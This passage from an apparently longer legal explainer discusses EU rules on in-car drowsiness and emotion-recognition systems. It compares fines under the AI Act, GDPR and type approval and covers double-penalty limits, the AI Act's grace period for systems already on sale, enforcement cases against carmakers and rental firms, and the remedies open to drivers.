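Suppose the drowsiness warning rarely works for the courier because the camera misreads her narrow eye openings. A complaint about this could fail even if every authority did its job. The Bundesnetzagentur cannot apply the AI Act's rules on accuracy and bias, because they do not bind the makers of vehicle safety components. The KBA may find that the model passed its approval test, which allows a system to miss more than half of drowsy episodes. The data protection authority could ask the parcel company whether it should use the camera for her, but it could not make the carmaker improve the software.

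The courier would have to rely on employment law, which requires her employer to protect her safety. Her employer could give her a van with a different system, but a private owner would have no employer to ask. The Commission could close this gap by adding tests for different groups of drivers to the vehicle rules.

### Maximum fines

| | AI Act | GDPR | Type approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most serious breaches | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover | €20 million or 4% | €30,000 per vehicle, if the Commission imposes the fine |
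| Other breaches | €15 million or 3% | €10 million or 2% | National penalties |
| False information to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% | No separate maximum | National penalties |
| Highest fine for a carmaker with a turnover of €100 billion | €7 billion | €4 billion | €6 billion for 200,000 cars |

For a large company, the maximum fine under the AI Act and the GDPR is the higher of a fixed sum and a percentage of turnover. The AI Act's top rate applies to prohibited practices such as the stress score, and its 3 per cent rate applies to failing to tell passengers about emotion recognition. Under type approval, the maximum fine rises with the number of cars, so a fault in a popular model could cost more than a breach of the AI Act.

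For small and medium-sized companies, the AI Act caps fines at the lower figure instead. A parcel company of that size with a turnover of €20 million would face a fine of at most €1.4 million for the stress score. The AI Omnibus extended this rule to small mid-caps, which are somewhat larger companies, but not for prohibited practices.

Germany has added fines of up to €50,000 for some breaches that the AI Act's list of fines leaves out, such as failing to explain a decision to the person affected. It does not fine public bodies. If a city's transport department read its drivers' emotions, the authority could order it to stop but could not fine it.

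### Two fines for the same conduct

The stress score breaches the AI Act and very likely the GDPR, so two authorities might want to fine the parcel company. Article 50 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits trying or punishing anyone twice in criminal proceedings for the same offence. The Court of Justice also applies this rule to administrative fines severe enough to be criminal in nature. To decide whether two offences are the same, it compares the facts rather than the names of the offences.

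For example, Italy's competition authority fined Volkswagen €5 million in 2016 over diesel cars with manipulated emissions software. German prosecutors fined the company €1 billion in 2018, and that fine became final while Volkswagen was still contesting the Italian one. In 2023 the Court held that Italy could not uphold its fine if both decisions concerned the same facts, unless the case met the strict conditions for an exception.

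A second fine for the same conduct is allowed only if the law makes it predictable that both sets of rules apply, the authorities coordinate and act close together in time, and the total is proportionate. A second fine is therefore risky if the authorities work separately. The German duty to share plans helps with coordination, and Article 99 of the AI Act requires an authority to consider earlier fines for the same conduct. Under the type-approval rules, the Commission may not add its own fine to a national penalty for the same infringement.

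The rule protects each company separately, so the Bundesnetzagentur could fine the supplier for selling the software and the data protection authority could fine the parcel company for using the data. A recall to repair a fault is not normally a punishment, so it can be combined with a fine.

### The grace period for systems already on sale

Article 111(2) of the AI Act exempts high-risk systems that are on the market before the high-risk duties begin, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. For emotion recognition, the cut-off is 2 December 2027. The original wording did not make clear whether the exemption covered only the units sold by then or also later copies.

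Under Recital 39 of the AI Omnibus, a company that lawfully sold at least one unit before the cut-off may go on selling units of the same type and model without meeting the new duties. This exemption has no end date for private users. If a system is intended for public authorities, its provider and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

Suppose a carmaker launches a model with mood-based lighting in May 2027 and regularly updates its software:

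| Date | Event | Do the high-risk duties apply? |
|---|---|---|
| May 2027 | The first car is sold | No, they have not started |
| January 2028 | An update fixes a security flaw | No |
| March 2029 | The factory builds another car with the same mood software | No |
| June 2029 | The carmaker retrains the software on new faces and its results change | Probably |
| February 2030 | An update also estimates stress and sends it to an insurer | Yes |

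The June 2029 update is the hardest to classify. Recital 177 of the original Act equates a "significant change" with a "substantial modification", meaning a change not foreseen in the first conformity assessment that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. But an exempt system never had a conformity assessment and may never have met the requirements, so there is nothing to compare the update with. Recital 39 is also inconsistent, since it says in one place that the design must remain "unchanged" and in another that a "significant" change ends the exemption. The article itself uses "significant", so small corrections should not end the exemption.

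The exemption applies to the AI system rather than to the car. A carmaker could therefore argue that it may put the same mood software into a new car model in 2029. New mood software would have to comply even in an old car model. Carmakers have a reason to launch such functions before December 2027 and then change them as little as possible, which could discourage them from correcting errors that affect older drivers.

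EDRi opposed the whole amendment, calling it "a rollback of AI safeguards before they even apply" in *The AI Omnibus* (2026). The original Act already included the grace period, but the clarification makes it more valuable to companies with long production runs.

Read literally, Article 111(2) exempts operators of older high-risk systems from more than the high-risk duties, because "this Regulation" applies to them only after a significant change and the article expressly preserves only the prohibitions. On that reading, a taxi company that has had to tell passengers about emotion recognition since August 2026 could stop doing so in December 2027. The better reading leaves the duty to inform in place, because the recital refers only to "additional" obligations and to the provisions for high-risk systems. The stress score gets no grace period on either reading, because the workplace ban continues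 to apply.

The grace period hardly matters for the compulsory warnings and other safety components under Section B. Article 111 now applies to them, with a cut-off of 2 August 2028, but almost none of the duties it would exempt them from apply to them anyway. If the Commission writes AI requirements into vehicle law, those rules will set their own dates. The Commission could phase them in, as the EU did with the warnings.

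### Cases so far

As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have announced a fine or order under the AI Act's ban on emotion recognition. The rules on fines took effect six months after the ban, and many member states still had no enforcement authority in mid-2026. The closest decision is still Hungary's fine on Budapest Bank under the GDPR.

Data protection authorities have acted against carmakers and rental companies, but the best-known cases concern cameras that film the street or systems that track the car's location. In 2022 the data protection authority of Lower Saxony fined Volkswagen €1.1 million. Austrian police had stopped a test car near Salzburg in 2019 and found cameras on it, which were recording traffic to develop a driver assistance system. The car had no signs to inform other road users, and Volkswagen had neither carried out an impact assessment nor signed a data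 processing agreement with the company that drove the car. The fine was small for a group with a turnover of about €250 billion, but the authority regarded the breaches as minor and Volkswagen cooperated.

The Dutch data protection authority investigated Tesla's Sentry Mode, which uses the car's outside cameras to watch for thieves and vandals. Tesla changed the function during the investigation, for example by making the headlights flash when the car records and by storing images for less time. The authority closed the case in 2023 without a fine and concluded that the owner, not Tesla, was legally responsible for the images. A carmaker could make the same argument about cabin images that never leave the car.

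In France, the CNIL fined the car rental company Ubeeqo €175,000 in 2022 for recording the location of its rented cars every 500 metres and keeping the data too long. The company said it needed the data to find stolen cars and help customers after accidents, but the CNIL found that these purposes did not justify almost constant tracking. A rental company that kept cabin data from every trip in case of a dispute would face the same objection.

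Vehicle authorities can require changes to driver monitoring without relying on privacy law. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States after the road safety agency there found that Autopilot's checks on driver attention might be inadequate, and it made the changes through a software update. European authorities could order a similar correction if a compulsory warning failed to meet the approval rules.

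### What individuals can do

A driver can start by requesting a copy of the data under Article 15 GDPR, which the controller normally has one month to provide. The courier can use this right to find out what scores her employer holds and who has seen them. Drivers will get little data from a car that deletes its measurements immediately.

She can then complain to the data protection authority where she lives, where she works or where the breach took place. If the authority does not tell her within three months how the complaint is progressing, she can go to court. Her position is weaker under the AI Act, because Article 85 lets anyone complain to a market surveillance authority but only requires the authority to take the complaint into account and follow its own procedures. She should therefore complain under both laws.

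If an employer uses a high-risk system to make a decision that significantly affects an employee, such as cutting her shifts, Article 86 of the AI Act entitles her to an explanation. Blinn had asked the legislators to clarify that market surveillance authorities supervise this right, and the German law now lets these authorities fine employers who ignore it.

People can claim compensation under Article 82 GDPR, including for distress. In 2023 the Court of Justice held in a case about Austria's postal service that a claimant must have suffered damage from the breach, but that the damage need not reach a minimum level of seriousness. In 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested about €100 for users who had only lost control of their data in a Facebook leak. An individual claim over mood-based lighting would therefore rarely justify the cost of a lawyer.

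Consumer organisations can reduce that cost by suing on behalf of many people. Since 27 July 2026, the EU directive on collective actions has also covered breaches of the AI Act, including those involving vehicle safety components. The directive protects consumers, so it can help car buyers but would not help couriers with a claim against their employer.

Owners may also be able to obtain technical data under the Data Act, the EU law on data from connected products. Bundesnetzagentur (2026) announced in May that it also enforces this law in Germany. The right belongs to the product's user, normally its owner or lessee, and covers data the manufacturer can readily obtain. It excludes conclusions drawn from the data, so a carmaker could probably withhold a mood label. For a delivery van, the user is the parcel company, which would still need a legal basis under the GDPR to receive a courier's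 personal data.

If a faulty warning contributes to a crash, an injured person can claim damages from the manufacturer. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt the new Product Liability Directive, which expressly treats software as a product. Agent Liability EU's *Future Proof The Authority Stack* explains that the directive also lets claimants request technical documents that the manufacturer holds. The new rules cover products placed on the market after that date, and the previous law still applies to older cars. The injured person must show that the system was defective and caused the harm, but courts may presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses to disclose the evidence.
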